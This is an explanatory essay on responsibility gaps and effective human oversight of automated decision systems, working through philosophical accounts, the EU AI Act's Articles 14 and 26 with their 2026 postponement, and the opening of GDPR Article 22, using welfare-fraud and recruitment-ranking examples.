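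A machine that learns while in use upsets this arrangement because it changes its own rules, so no manual can list in advance what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that overall waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Such a lift also makes errors as it learns, because it improves by trial and error. Matthias concluded that society must either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, in which no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility for harms caused through machines.

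The argument is weaker for a fraud score. The provider can train the software, freeze it and test it on old claims before release, so its error rate need not surprise anyone. But Matthias also stresses the opacity of neural networks, and that problem remains. Engineers can test such a network but cannot inspect it to see what it has learned.

He also concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. This is a large concession, though he treats it as a side issue. Somebody chose to install a lift that was bound to make mistakes, although nobody foresaw this particular wait. Somebody at the welfare office likewise chose to use a score that would sometimes be wrong.

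Another footnote contains Matthias's objection to human oversight, which concerns software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He argues that requiring an expert to verify each diagnosis would be pointless, because nobody would need the machines if there were an expert for each one. This argument goes too far, because an expert who has no time to check every case may have time to check the positive results, which in his example are more likely to be wrong.

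Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one gap of at least four:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for a harm, because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Their example is an avoidable car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- **Moral accountability:** people cannot explain their own actions to each other, like a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for her diagnosis.
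- **Public accountability:** public bodies cannot explain their decisions to citizens, for example because private contractors now do much of the work.
- **Active responsibility:** people who design or use a system do not see their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

They also argue that a gap can appear even when a machine does not learn. Bureaucracies produced culpability gaps long before AI, because many people each contribute a little to a decision and none of them controls or understands the whole. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. A partly automated car involves even more contributors: the driver, the carmaker, the software suppliers, the other drivers whose data the system uses, the agency that sets standards and the one that issues licences.

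The division is useful because a remedy for one gap can leave the others open. A rule that makes the office pay for every wrongly stopped payment would compensate the family without explaining why their payment was stopped. Software that explains its scores would help the caseworker answer the family's questions, but would not give her the time to act on the explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "solutionism" for the belief that one legal or technical fix will close all the gaps.

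### Whether the gaps exist, and whether they matter

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* distinguishes two ways of denying that there are responsibility gaps. Some deniers appeal to the standards that people had to meet, and think no responsibility is left over to assign. Others think some is left over, and that the usual methods of tracing responsibility will identify who bears it.

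An example from Matthias gives the appeal to standards some support. A technician steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a delay of 20 minutes, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. Matthias does not find this troubling, so a denier can ask why it should trouble anyone when a learning vehicle falls into the same hole. One answer is that nobody causes a sandstorm, whereas one organisation sells a faulty fraud score and another chooses to use it. A second answer is that the family who lost their rent money never agreed to share the cost of the experiment.

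The claim that responsibility can always be traced to someone holds more often than Matthias allowed, because somebody nearly always decided to use the system. There may be several such people, and each has duties and must answer for the decision. But they may not be to blame for a particular harm, because each may have acted reasonably given what they knew.

*Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* lists further sceptics, including Tigard, who thinks that there is no responsibility gap once the concepts are clear, and List, who suggests that AI systems might themselves bear responsibility, as organisations do. The comparison is doubtful for the systems that offices use today. A fraud-scoring system, unlike an organisation, has no money to pay compensation and no members who can change its rules after a complaint.

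*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, as its title indicates, defends accepting the gaps as harmless or even good. John Danaher has also described an alternative that he calls responsibilisation, in which people face a tragic choice and accept responsibility for making it. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* extends the idea to a radiologist who defers to software she cannot understand. A hospital or a minister can take on responsibility by promising to explain any harm and pay compensation for it. The promise does not make anyone blameworthy who wasn't already, and a caseworker whose manager tells her to "take responsibility" has not accepted it voluntarily.

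Part of the disagreement comes from the term itself. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and proposes replacing it with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". This seems sensible, because an office whose staff lack information needs a different remedy from one whose staff have the information but no power to use it.

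### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven asked what kind of control would keep people responsible, rather than who is to blame once control has gone. They argue that a person's presence is not enough for such control, since she might only be "pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", a phrase they take from Horowitz and Scharre.

One account of human control starts from a theory of everyday action by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a person in the street who needs help, recognise that he ought to go out, and be unable to do it. He has an excuse, because the process behind his behaviour does not respond to a reason he accepts. Someone who has been brainwashed also has an excuse,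 because the process is not her own. But someone who knowingly leaves an important choice to a coin toss is still responsible for the outcome.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and from this they derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. In one example, software appeared to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without fail. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and the software had learned to recognise snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Besides being right about the cases it has processed, the software must be disposed to give a different answer if the relevant facts were different, and the same answer if only irrelevant facts changed.

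**Tracing** requires at least one person in the design or use of the system who can understand what it does and what effects it may have. She must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. She need not be present when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it crashes, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Similarly, a pilot should check before take-off whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he could have checked and did not, his responsibility traces back to that failure. If he checked properly but the designers had hidden a fault, responsibility traces back to them. Designers therefore have a duty not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

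The same person must both understand an AI system and accept that they will answer for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that they will answer for it but overestimate what it can do. Together they meet the requirements of tracing, but no single person does, which leaves a responsibility gap.

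Under this theory, the EGE's "thus", which links control to responsibility, holds almost by definition, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built their idea of control out of conditions for being responsible. Whether anybody has such control remains an open question. They also present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions and do not claim that the two are sufficient. A person can meet both conditions and still act wrongly. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both and is guilty of the attack.

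Tracking is hard to measure because it concerns cases that have not happened. Testers can approximate it by altering one fact at a time in a large sample of files and recording whether the output changes when it should. But somebody has to choose which facts should matter. The minister may want lower spending, the caseworker wants to treat people fairly, and the claimant wants the rent paid. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the condition can still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they differ over whose reasons count. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, which is realistic, but an office would then need to set a threshold.

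The problem with tracing is the phrase "in the position to understand". A manager with a 200-page manual on his shelf is arguably in that position. An examiner could test what he knows about the software's weak points, but would find it harder to tell whether he accepts that he will have to answer for them. He has good reason to sign a form saying so before anything goes wrong and to deny it afterwards.

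### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole system of people and machines. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask instead about the individual overseer. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

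- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives her only a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and to know what would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on any of the actions open to her and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could keep her mind on it.
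- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to the other interests involved.

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions (power, knowledge and self-control) is morally responsible. They equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions, so making sure that somebody is responsible is not enough to make oversight work. For example, a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and deliberately overrides high rankings for people of colour meets all three conditions. He is fully responsible for what he does, but his intentions make him useless as a safeguard.

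All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not specify how much of each is enough. They also accept that several people can be responsible for the same risk, so an overseer's responsibility need not reduce that of the organisation that employs her.

Employers influence the intentions of the people who oversee AI. If staff must write a report every time they override the software, some will let a bad output stand because they doubt that they could justify the override. In four workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small and focused on interface design, so they are weak evidence of how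 common the problem is, but they show how a well-meaning person can come to dislike the task.

### Four minutes per file

We can now apply the two theories to the caseworker. The software gives a family's claim a score of 87 out of 100 and flags it as probable fraud. Every month the father moves a large sum between two accounts of his own, and the software has counted these deposits as undeclared income. Anyone who compared the statements from both accounts would see this, but that would take 15 minutes and the caseworker has four. She reads the summary, finds nothing odd and approves the flag, and the family stops receiving its rent money.

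On Sterz and colleagues' account, she has causal power because she could have rejected the flag. She is also rested and wants to do her job well. But she lacks epistemic access, so she is not responsible for failing to prevent this error. She is still one of its causes and owes the family an honest explanation of what she did.

She may still have failed in another duty. After a week in the job she must have noticed that four minutes are too few. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, users are obliged to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do. She should have told her manager that this one did not. If she kept quiet for a year, she deserves some blame, though less if colleagues who complained lost their jobs.

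Tracking fails for the whole arrangement of software, caseworker and time limit. The office wants to stop fraudulent claims and pay honest ones, but it would have stopped this claim whether the deposits were hidden wages or the father's own savings. A more diligent caseworker would barely change that. The office could correct the software, or send every claim with such deposits to staff who have an hour for each. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists.

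Tracing leads to the manager who set the limit. If he had timed the work and knew that four minutes were too few, he is responsible and deserves blame. If he never asked, he is like the pilot who skipped his checks. If the provider assured him that its tests had shown four minutes to be enough, but it had run no such tests, the provider is responsible. The provider may also have honestly expected the office to catch errors of this kind, while the manager honestly believed that the provider had removed them. Then perhaps nobody deserves blame for the stopped payment. The office still owes the family an explanation and their money, and both organisations have a duty to fix the problem now that they know about it.

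If the caseworker instead has forty minutes for the file, she meets all four conditions and is responsible if she overlooks the transfers. How much blame she deserves depends on how easy the transfers were to see. The table shows this improved version with one condition removed at a time.

| What she loses | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She sees the transfers and rejects the flag, but the software stops the payment anyway | Whoever supplied or tolerated an override that does not work. Her duty is to report it |
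| Epistemic access | The file contains statements from only one of the two accounts | Whoever decided what the file should contain, unless she knew that something was missing and did not ask |
| Self-control | She is at the end of a double shift and can no longer concentrate | The manager who ordered the shift. If she came to work drunk, she is |
| Fitting intentions | She sees the transfers but approves the flag to avoid writing a report | She is, and deserves blame. The manager shares it if he made overrides so burdensome |

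In the rows on knowledge and self-control, whether she is responsible depends on how she lost the condition. The four conditions describe only her state when she decides, so tracing is needed to take account of what happened earlier.

The theories also give different results for a manager who understands everything and sets the four-minute limit because wrongly stopped payments save money. The caseworker is then an ineffective overseer, but the arrangement responds to the manager's reasons, even though they are bad, and can be traced back to him. By analogy with the commander who orders an unlawful attack, it is under meaningful human control. That is the right result for deciding whom to blame, but it does not help the family.

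### The moral crumple zone

An office in this position may find it convenient to say that a trained member of staff approved the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for that person's role. A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it by shifting blame to a human operator who had little real control. The EGE also used the term, and contrasted people in this role with those who are "well placed to take responsibility for what they do".

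In a responsibility gap, nobody meets the conditions for blame, whereas in a crumple zone somebody is blamed without meeting them. A gap can lead to a crumple zone because people who have suffered a harm want someone to answer for it, and the person whose name is on the file is the easiest to find. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Danaher's point that a gap in culpability may feed the desire for a scapegoat.

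This is unfair to the caseworker, and it also leaves the cause of the error in place. If the office disciplines her and hires a replacement, the new caseworker will have four minutes too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that courts may struggle to enforce responsibility against people who lacked the relevant control, so the family may not get a verdict either.

Not everyone at the end of a chain of decisions is in a crumple zone, though. A caseworker with forty minutes, complete files and a working override might also say that the software misled her. Judging her excuse requires comparing what she needed to prevent the harm with what the office gave her. The four conditions are a good checklist for this, and an office could go through them before anything goes wrong.

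### "Humanwashing" and a defence of oversight

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that talk of human oversight often serves mainly to reassure people. They compare it to greenwashing, in which companies advertise their products as kinder to the environment than they are. The phrase "human in the loop" suggests safety, they argue, but doesn't specify what the human does. The law can encourage companies to make such claims, as they show with the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission later withdrew. The directive excluded systems in which a human played a role, so companies had a reason to claim that a human was involved.

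Wilson and colleagues also object to the loop metaphor. In a robot, information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the motors, so an engineer can put a person into an actual loop. A benefit decision draws on many sources and does not normally feed back into them. This objection matters less, because the terms human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop still mark a difference in what happens to the family's rent when the caseworker does nothing. Wilson and colleagues themselves want designers to ask whether a machine acts unless somebody halts it.

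Their practical test is better than their point about language. They advise asking whether the human in the loop helps to train the system or takes part in its decisions. If she takes part in decisions, the next questions are what effect she is supposed to have and whether there is any evidence of it. If there is none, the claim of human oversight is probably humanwashing. The welfare office would need figures on how many flags its staff reject, and how many of the flags they approve later prove wrong, to know whether its reviewers have any effect.

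A defender of oversight can accept this test. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, concede that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". They define oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation must assign and train people, so a person who merely signs off is not exercising it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

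They also spread the task over several layers. Someone checks individual outputs in real time and can halt or correct them. Other people watch how the system performs over weeks or months and can retrain or redesign it. Compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. In the welfare office, an analyst who read six months of successful appeals would probably notice how many concerned transfers between a claimant's own accounts. She could have the software corrected and show the manager that four minutes are too few, neither of which the caseworker can do.

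More layers also involve more people, each of whom can assume that someone else will catch the error. Gaube and colleagues reply that the organisation must give each person explicit tasks and responsibilities. That is necessary but not enough, since the programmers and commanders in the weapons example also had clear tasks. At least one person must also know the system's weak points, accept that she will answer for them, and have enough authority to change the time limit or switch the software off.

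## How the AI Act builds human oversight into a system

The AI Act splits human oversight of a high-risk AI system between its provider and its deployer. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively (Article 14), and the deployer must choose those people and equip them for the task (Article 26). Neither duty applies yet, because the EU postponed both in 2026. The first systems must comply from 2 December 2027.

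A recruitment tool shows how the two duties work together. Suppose a furniture retailer receives 400 applications for a job in its accounts department and has time to interview 20 people. It buys software that scores each application from 0 to 100 and ranks them. One applicant, an experienced bookkeeper, spent two years caring for her father. The software treats the gap in her employment as a sign of unreliability and ranks her 212th.

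### Why a human recruiter does not change the risk class

Both duties depend on the tool being high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. Under the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot avoid this classification by pointing out that a recruiter picks the interviewees. Classification depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system. Human involvement cannot alter that purpose, so it "has no effect on the classification". In *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the law firm DLA Piper likewise reads the employment chapter to mean that a tool may be high-risk even if a recruiter formally decides, as long as the tool's output heavily influences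 who advances.

Systems that pose no significant risk are exempt, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A provider may cite the human's role as evidence that the system's task is minor. But the exemption never covers profiling, which normally includes scoring applicants on their personal histories. The provider also cannot avoid the rules by selling the scoring and the ranking as separate modules, because the Commission would assess the combination as one system.

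The Commission's position is sensible because, if a human presence lowered a system's risk class, a provider could avoid the duty of effective oversight by adding an ineffective overseer. The abandoned AI Liability Directive would have created a similar incentive.

If the retailer used a general-purpose chatbot instead of specialist software to rank the applications, it might owe the duties of both articles. The European Commission explains that, under Article 25, a company can take on the provider's obligations if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

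The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also still appear to be a draft. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page. Secure Privacy, a compliance-software company, reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* that the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of the year.

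### What the provider must build

The current text of Article 14, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, has five paragraphs. **Paragraph 1** requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Oversight therefore depends partly on the product's design. If the ranking tool shows only the top 20 applicants and hides the rest, even an excellent recruiter cannot find the bookkeeper.

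**Paragraph 2** sets the aim of oversight, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It applies particularly to risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. The provider should therefore test whether the software penalises career breaks, and correct any penalty, before relying on a recruiter to notice. It should also expect some employers to reject everyone below a certain score without reading further. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the paragraph into questions for providers and employers: which oversight measure addresses each risk they have identified, and has training taught the overseers to recognise those risks?

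**Paragraph 3** requires oversight measures proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Where technically feasible, the provider can build them into the system, for example as a screen that explains each score. The provider can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as reading some of the low-ranked applications before closing the vacancy.

The provider may use either type or both, so it can leave much of the oversight to the employer. It also has a commercial reason to ask for little, since software that needs a day of human review per vacancy is harder to sell. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, argue that this division of duties is one reason the Act only partly supports fair decisions. They also criticise the lack of rules on organisational oversight and on how long oversight must last.

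**Paragraph 4** lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers. The table applies them to the ranking tool.

| The overseer must be able to | In the ranking tool | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The manual warns that scores are unreliable after a career break, and a chart shows unusual patterns | The Act does not fix how deep the understanding must go |
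| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Training covers the tendency, and the screen repeats the warning | People can know about a tendency and still give in to it |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | The screen explains that a score of 41 is not a 41 per cent chance of doing the job well | A persuasive explanation can increase over-reliance |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter can move any applicant onto the interview list, or ignore the ranking | This power covers particular situations, and not whether the company should use the tool at all |
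| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Ranking stops, applications return to their order of arrival, and no rejection letters go out | Someone must work out in advance what a safe state is |

The paragraph requires the provider only to supply the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled" to do these things, not to ensure that they do them. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" further weakens all five items. Item (d) also gives overseers less than human-in-command control, which remains with the retailer's management.

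### Two people for a biometric match

**Paragraph 5** adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only provision in Article 14 that expressly requires a human in the loop.

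The second check catches more errors if the two people work "separately". Suppose each wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4 per cent. If the second checker sees the first one's verdict, or if a strong resemblance misleads them both, the figure rises towards 20. The second check also causes more true matches to be rejected. If each person independently confirms 90 per cent of true matches, both will confirm only 81 per cent.

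The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The exception therefore requires legislation, but it covers fields where a false match may lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

Article 26 preserves some protection when police search for a suspect in footage recorded earlier. They generally need authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They may not base a decision that has adverse legal effects on a person solely on the system's output.

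### What the employer must arrange

Under the second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26*, the central duty of deployers is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For the retailer, a competent recruiter is one who can judge an accountant's application, and her training should teach her this tool's weak points. She has authority if she can invite the applicant in 212th place without asking the manager who bought the software. Support could include a technician to call and enough time to read, although the Act does not mention time.

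Employers can easily assume that appointing someone to oversee an AI system is enough to comply with the Act. The IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart can identify the recruiter and her manager, but it cannot show that she understands the tool or that anyone will accept her override.

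The retailer has several other duties:

- It must use the tool according to the provider's instructions, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative.
- It must monitor the tool. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority.
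- It must keep the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period, normally at least six months.
- It must tell applicants that it uses the tool on them. If it uses the tool on its own staff, for example to choose whom to promote, it must first inform them and their representatives.

An applicant whom the retailer rejects may also be able to ask for an explanation under Article 86.

Article 26 lets the employer organise its own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. If the provider's instructions say only that someone should review the ranking, the retailer decides whether the recruiter gets ten minutes or two days. She could end up in the same position as the caseworker with four minutes per file, and the retailer's paperwork would still look correct. An authority could object that ten minutes is not the "necessary support", but the article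 sets no minimum time to back that objection.

The employer also has to choose between a human-in-the-loop and a human-on-the-loop. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), assigns this decision to the deployer in its guide to Article 14 and asks the provider to supply the technical means for either. AESIA usually recommends a human-in-the-loop for high-risk uses because some harms to fundamental rights are hard to reverse. By contrast, *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines an overseer as someone who can intervene without being a necessary link in every decision, which makes oversight a human-on-the-loop task. A well-prepared person in that position may protect people better than someone who approves every output without thinking.

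The ranking tool does not fit neatly into either arrangement. The recruiter is in the loop for the 20 people she invites, because nobody gets an interview until she acts. The other 380 are rejected if she does nothing. Reading all 400 applications at five minutes each would take her about 33 hours, and a retailer with that much time would hardly need the tool. As a reasonable compromise, she could read the top 40, a random sample of the rest, and every application whose rank depends heavily on one factor. She would then see the bookkeeper's application, because its rank depends heavily on the career break.

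### A working override and its record

The recruiter opens the bookkeeper's application and sees the score, the factors that lowered it and the warning about career breaks. She reads the covering letter, which explains the gap. She moves the bookkeeper onto the interview list and enters a reason, and the software sends the invitation. Then she searches for other applicants with career breaks and finds 14 with surprisingly low scores. The retailer reports the pattern to the provider, which can correct the software for every customer.

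AESIA recommends that the system record both the action it proposed and the action the person finally took. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a forum that the Commission hosts, asks for more. Its example is a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, could the hospital show what she saw, what confidence score the system displayed, which version of the model produced it and what else she knew? A record that answers such questions for the retailer might look like this:

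| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Rank 212 of 400, score 41, no interview |
| Version | Model 3.2, with the settings for this vacancy |
| Information on screen | Full application, score, main factors, warning about career breaks |
| Decision | Override by the recruiter: invite to interview |
| Reason | Two-year gap due to family care, ten years of relevant experience |
| Time | Opened at 10:04, decided at 10:11 |
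| Effect | Invitation sent at 10:12 |
| Follow-up | 14 similar applications reviewed, pattern reported to the provider |

The line on the effect shows whether the override worked or only changed what was on the recruiter's screen. The lines on the information and the reason let someone else assess whether she exercised any judgement. A log that reads only "status changed, user 17, 10:11" might satisfy part of the recording duty in Article 12, but it would reveal almost nothing about her oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues more generally that a record can meet the letter of the logging duty and still fail to support a finding that effective oversight was possible. It adds that even a well-structured record is only evidence and does not by itself fulfil the duty of oversight.

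The retailer would need the same details for the rankings the recruiter did not change in order to find the errors she misses. If it keeps logs for only six months, the evidence may be gone when an applicant first suspects discrimination after eight months.

### When oversight counts as effective

Melanie Fink's May 2026 commentary on Article 14 organises the requirements around three markers of effectiveness, which Leiden University's *Human in the loop* summarises as the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. The Act is fairly specific about the first two. Overseers must be able to override and stop the system, and they need competence and training. The Act is much less specific about the environment. It mentions "support" and awareness of automation bias, but not workload, deadlines or a manager's attitude to overrides. Fink's markers also correspond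 roughly to causal power, epistemic access and self-control in the account by Sterz and colleagues. No marker corresponds to the fourth condition, fitting intentions, although a bad environment can worsen a person's intentions.

Fink also distinguishes three roles a human can have. In an output-oriented role, the recruiter checks whether the ranking is right. In a process-oriented role, she makes sure the procedure treats applicants fairly, for instance by listening to their objections. In an accountability-oriented role, she answers for the result.

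Fink doubts that people are good at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs, but thinks they can give affected persons the "ear" they are entitled to. She advises organisations to define the goal of oversight in advance and match it to tasks humans can do well. She also warns against setting civil servants up for failure, as happens in a moral crumple zone.

This advice suits the retailer. The recruiter would struggle to prove that the bookkeeper's score should be 67 instead of 41, but she can easily understand why someone left work for two years. The retailer should therefore give applicants a way to explain such things before it rejects them. A private employer has a weaker legal duty to listen than the public authorities that Fink studies, so the retailer might have to do this voluntarily.

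The Act does not specify what share of errors an overseer must catch for oversight to count as "effective", or how to test her. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the tool has an override button and that the recruiter attended a course, but only an experiment can show whether she would have found the bookkeeper.

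AESIA proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the software deliberately produces some wrong outputs in a test environment and the deployer observes whether staff notice. AESIA keeps the mode out of live use because it could cause real errors. The idea is good, but the test also needs to count mistaken overrides. Suppose the software misjudges ten of 100 test applications. A recruiter who corrects all ten but wrongly changes 40 others would get a perfect result if the deployer counted only the planted errors, even though the number of errors rose from ten to 40. Staff may also be more alert than usual because they know it is a test.

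The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" is reasonable because software that ranks applicants does not need the same controls as an insulin pump. But it also lets a provider argue that its product did not need one of the five abilities. The provider makes that judgement first, and an authority might not review it until something has gone wrong. Laux (2025) observes that the Act, even combined with technical standards, leaves developers and users ample discretion and so relies on local human judgment.

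Paragraph 2 has a narrower aim than the EGE had in mind. Corrêa and colleagues point out that much of the literature and the Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines connect human oversight with human autonomy, but Article 14 does not state autonomy as an objective. It does not mention democracy either, although the Act as a whole aims to protect it. A retailer can therefore comply by lowering the risk of discrimination, without giving the recruiter or the applicants any more say over how it hires. Unlike the EGE, Article 14 also does not link control to responsibility. The overseer must have certain abilities, but the article does not settle who deserves blame if she misses an error, and Corrêa and colleagues note that the Act does not directly regulate liability.

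One argument for the narrower aim is that an inspector can investigate whether oversight reduced the number of applicants the tool wrongly rejected, but would find it much harder to decide whether oversight increased human autonomy. The reference to fundamental rights also restores part of what this aim leaves out, because those rights include dignity and non-discrimination.

### The missing standard

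Technical standards should eventually supply some of the detail. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider's system meets the requirements the standard covers. The draft standard for Article 14 is prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight.

In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025, according to an October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, but the others, including the one on oversight, were still in development. The Commission also plans guidelines on the duties themselves, since its draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only classification.

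In the meantime, AESIA's non-binding guide is among the more concrete texts available. AESIA developed it through Spain's pilot regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out the rules with the authorities, and last revised it in December 2025. It lists 32 documents for providers and deployers, from a manual for the forced-error mode to a paper explaining the choice between human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight. These documents would help an inspector find out what a company intended, but a company could produce all 32 and still have a recruiter who never looks beyond the top 20.

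### The postponement

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the compliance dates for high-risk systems. Systems in the Annex III areas, including recruitment, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The core requirements stayed the same, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

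The main argument for the delay is that the rules were due to apply before the tools for complying with them existed. The regulation gives the late standards as one reason, and several member states had yet to set up the authorities that would supervise the Act. Without a standard, a small provider would have to guess what effective oversight requires, and might have to redesign its product when the standard arrived.

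But the delay leaves applicants without the protection the EU had promised them for another sixteen months, although data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply. It also lets industry benefit from deadlines that the standards bodies missed, and those bodies may miss the next one too. Some of the duties never depended on a technical standard. The retailer can already choose a competent recruiter and give her the authority to override a ranking. The case for delay is convincing for the design requirements in Article 14, but much weaker for the deployer's duty to appoint suitable people under Article 26(2), since an overseer can do some good even when the provider's instructions are poor. The EU could have postponed the design requirements and kept at least part of that duty.

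Older systems may be exempt for longer. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but private employers have no such deadline. If the retailer bought its ranking tool in 2025 and the provider never changes the design significantly, Articles 14 and 26 might never apply to it.

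## When a decision counts as made by a human under data protection law

The AI Act may never apply to the retailer's old ranking tool, but the GDPR already does, because it governs the use of applicants' personal data regardless of when the company bought the software. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that have serious effects on them and are "based solely on automated processing". Because of the word "solely", Article 22 does not apply if a recruiter really decides who gets an interview, and a rejected applicant then has none of the rights it provides.

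### Article 22 step by step

Whether Article 22 applies, and what follows if it does, depends on five questions:

1. **Is there a decision?** The GDPR does not define the word. Its preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention.
2. **Is it based solely on automated processing?** This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone's work, finances, health, reliability or similar traits.
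3. **Does it have a legal effect, or affect the person in a similarly significant way?** Stopping a benefit has a legal effect. Rejecting a job application leaves the applicant's legal position as it was, but it is significant. Recommending a film is neither.
4. **Does an exception apply?** There are three. The decision may be necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law may authorise it, or the person may have given explicit consent.
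5. **Which safeguards follow?** The person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, must meet further conditions.

A fully automated decision with a serious effect is unlawful unless an exception covers it. The CJEU calls this a "prohibition in principle", so the person affected does not have to object first.

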